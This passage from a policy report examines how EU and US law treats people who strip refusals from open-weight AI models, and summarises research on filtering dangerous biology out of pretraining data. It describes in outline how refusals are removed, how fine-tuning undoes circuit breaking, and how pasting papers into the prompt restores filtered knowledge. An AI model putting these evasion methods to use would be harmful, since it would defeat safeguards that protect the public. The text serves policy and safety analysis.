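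The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet its test, which it described as mainly forward-looking. It reasoned that the original developer can't foresee how a very large modification will change the systemic risk. By that logic, the original developer remains responsible for smaller changes, including the removal of refusals, which is easy to foresee. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer then has to assess and reduce that risk, even if the weights are open, and safeguards such as refusals don't remove that duty.

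Crossing the threshold would change little for most independent builders. Their duties would cover only the modification. If the original model posed no systemic risk and they released their version under an open licence, they would mainly have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, and they would not have to restore the model's refusals.

European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) describes the law as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities. The amount of computing is a convenient proxy for capability, but CERRE (2025), a regulation think tank, argues that it may quickly become a poor guide to risk. It is an especially poor guide for uncensored models, because their makers add little capability and mostly make existing capability available. CERRE also points out that the Act is written for a fairly simple chain from a model's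 developer to the company that uses it, whereas developers build on one another's models and combine several in one product.

The wording does leave the Commission some room to argue that stripping the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. The amount of computing used is only an indication, and Technology's Legal Edge, a law firm's blog, notes that whether a change is significant depends on the individual case. A builder could answer with the Commission's *General FAQ*, according to which modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed the one-third threshold. Neither document is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

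Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the one-third rule in its summary of the EU's 2026 amendments to the Act. The 10²⁵ threshold may be overdue for revision. In April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass it and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The ban on nudification tools, covered earlier, is much more likely to apply to a lone builder, because it depends on what a system produces.

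The European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to inspect general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office prefers technical discussions with providers and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. So far the Commission has concentrated on companies. In November, it was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

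These methods suit firms that have lawyers and could lose access to the European market. They would be hard to use on Audnai, the pseudonymous maker of the hacking versions of GLM-5.3. A developer also cannot easily pass its duties on by contract. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) outlines terms for a developer and a customer to agree who handles compliance, but someone who downloads a model from a hub never negotiates with its developer.

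### The American framework

The United States has less law to apply. 商傳媒 notes that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August 2026, a few weeks after AI agents had broken into several companies, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework asks companies to let the government preview powerful new models before releasing them to the public (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

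The White House framework for vetting AI models does not cover open models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported the exemption on 5 August, the day after officials met the big technology companies. A Japanese technology column, クラウド Watch's *オープンウエイトは審査対象外 米AI安全審査に残る奇妙な線引き* (2026), called this a strange place to draw the line. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the White House had still not published the text in September, so outsiders could not easily check the details.

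The column makes a fair point that open models need early testing more than closed ones do. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model after its release, the company can restrict access or switch the model off, but the developer of an open model can act only before release.

Despite the exemption, the government can still test open models after their release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.3 within weeks of release, but by then people had already removed the model's refusals. Ending the exemption might not have prevented this, because Z.ai is a Chinese company and could have declined to take part. Even a compulsory review of new models would not cover someone who modifies an old one.

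### Criminal and civil liability

Ordinary criminal law applies to individuals however little computing they use. A person who breaks into a hospital's network with GLM-5.3 commits the same crime as someone who does it by hand. The person who modified the model is harder to prosecute. In the United States, a conviction for aiding a crime generally requires intent to help it happen, and someone who publishes a model for everybody usually has no particular crime in mind. WormGPT's seller was more exposed to prosecution for having advertised it for crime.

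Britain's Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data if the supplier believes that someone is likely to use it for hacking. A label such as "for offensive cyber" could be evidence of that belief. But penetration testers use similar tools legally, so the prosecution would still have to prove what the builder believed.

A victim can also sue for damages, which requires less proof than a criminal conviction. But it is hard to show that the builder's carelessness caused the harm when a stranger chose to commit the crime. The victim may not know which of several thousand uncensored models the criminal used. The US Supreme Court rejected a somewhat similar claim in Twitter v. Taamneh (2023). It held that social media companies had not aided a terrorist attack just by running services that the terrorists' organisation used along with everyone else. A court might be less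 forgiving of someone who had deliberately removed a safeguard.

Most hobbyists could not pay the damages from a serious cyberattack even if they lost in court. The organisers of the pandemic hackathon proposed making the original developer liable and requiring it to carry insurance, which would shift the cost to a party more able to pay. By contrast, a 2024 EU directive extends product liability to software but exempts free and open-source software that volunteers and others supply outside a commercial activity.

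### Leaving out the dangerous knowledge

Removing a model's refusals is useful to an attacker only if the model has learned something dangerous. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether developers could prevent a model from learning dangerous material by filtering it out of the pretraining text. The team came mainly from EleutherAI, which made GPT-J, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

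The researchers chose biology that is relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so that they could publish the work. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 scientific documents, then searched the training data for texts containing at least two of them. The strong version of the filter discarded all of these texts, about 8 percent of the documents in the main stage of pretraining. Some were harmless, since advice to cover your cough may use the same words as a paper on a dangerous virus. In the last stage of training only, the weak version used a second program to keep the texts that seemed safe. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

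The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filters. The main test was a set of multiple-choice questions about the filtered subject. When the researchers withheld the list of possible answers, the models trained with the filters did no better than chance. These models matched the unfiltered model on general tests that left out biology.

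The team attacked the models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 training steps (single updates to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, typically fail within a few hundred steps.

Circuit breaking, one of the best of those safeguards, trains a model so that its internal activity becomes scrambled when a dangerous subject comes up. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to undo it. Fine-tuning on the same articles gave no knowledge of dangerous biology to models whose training data had been filtered to exclude it.

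A model that refuses to explain something still has the explanation in its weights, so abliteration only has to uncover it. If the model never learned the explanation, an attacker has to find the facts, write them up as training text and train the model on them.

The 10,000 steps are a small amount of training. They used 300 million tokens, about three times as much text as the fine-tuning example above, but only 0.05 percent of the amount used to pretrain these models. Under the Commission's one-third rule, somebody could train them on 600 times as much text before becoming a provider. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They expect good training text to be the main obstacle, since the harmless set they used, together with its tests, cost its makers more than $200,000. But they also say nobody knows how much effort a dangerous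 set would take to assemble, or how well it would work.

An attacker may not need to retrain the model. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on summaries of scientific papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary, and a model connected to a search engine can find such passages itself. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models fail these questions even with the summary in the prompt, but no combination of safeguards withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text.

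OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support the same conclusion. The company had filtered hazardous biology out of the model's pretraining data, yet the altered version still came close to o3 in that subject. OpenAI did not train an unfiltered version for comparison, so the tests don't show how much the filter helped.

O'Brien and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Lee and colleagues that reached similar conclusions about missing knowledge with much smaller models. O'Brien's team also tested another group's model, whose makers had filtered out toxic and generally harmful text, and found that it was not consistently harder to misalign by fine-tuning than unfiltered models. This fits the Harvard finding that a model trained on some 4chan posts was easier to clean up afterwards. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts found in relatively few documents, but not for inclinations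 such as rudeness or a willingness to help with crime, which a model can show without specific knowledge.

If they are right, filtering would have prevented few of the cases described so far. GPT-4chan needed an attitude and a vocabulary, which Kilcher taught it with millions of posts. Finding a flaw in a browser depends on general programming skill, which developers want their models to have. Missing knowledge is easy to restore in image models, because a few photographs are enough to teach a model one woman's face. Filtering is most promising for knowledge that is rare, technical and hard to write down correctly, such as how to make a biological weapon.

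The experiment was limited to fairly small models without chat training, and to multiple-choice questions. A developer would also have to filter the data before pretraining, so the method can't help with models that are already public. An attacker could choose one of those, or a new one from a developer that did not filter its data. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, argues that Chinese open models have weaker safeguards and are harder for Western regulators to reach.

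### What stricter rules would cost

A threshold low enough to cover Hartford's training run would also cover a student teaching a model Icelandic or a hospital adapting one to its own records, because all three use similar amounts of computing. The Commission defends its high threshold by arguing that most developers should be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden.

Lawmakers could instead target the deliberate removal of safeguards from very capable models. Such a law would not affect the student or the hospital, but it might affect safety researchers. The BadLlama team removed refusals to warn people, and Arditi and colleagues did it to learn how refusals work. A research exemption would require somebody to decide whether people like Kilcher count as researchers. Banning only the publication of modified weights, and not their creation, would avoid much of this difficulty,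 though research that depends on sharing models, such as the work on emergent misalignment, might need an exception.

Open models also spread power, as Weidmann argues and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Google could afford compulsory insurance more easily than a volunteer group like the early EleutherAI. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by regulating only the most capable models, which small groups can't afford to train. Small groups would still suffer, though, if large developers responded by publishing fewer weights.

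Filtering training data raises a different worry about power, because users can't restore missing information as easily as they can remove a refusal they dislike. A government could use the same method to produce a model trained without any information about a massacre that the government wants people to forget. Developers can partly address this by filtering narrowly and publishing what they removed. O'Brien and colleagues released their code and models, so anyone can check their work. An authoritarian government would not be so open, but it could filter its models even if nobody else used the method for safety.

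Biologists would also lose something, because the researchers chose to remove too much rather than too little. Both scientists and attackers could make up for some of this loss by pasting papers into the prompt.

The people most likely to obey any of these rules are the least likely to cause harm. A ransomware seller, for example, will not publish a summary of his training data. But the sellers and users of criminal tools mostly rely on models modified by other people, many of whom do not want to break the law. Hartford and Weidmann publish under their own names and would probably take a clear legal ban seriously. If they and others like them obeyed a ban, both criminals and novelists would have fewer ready-made models to use.
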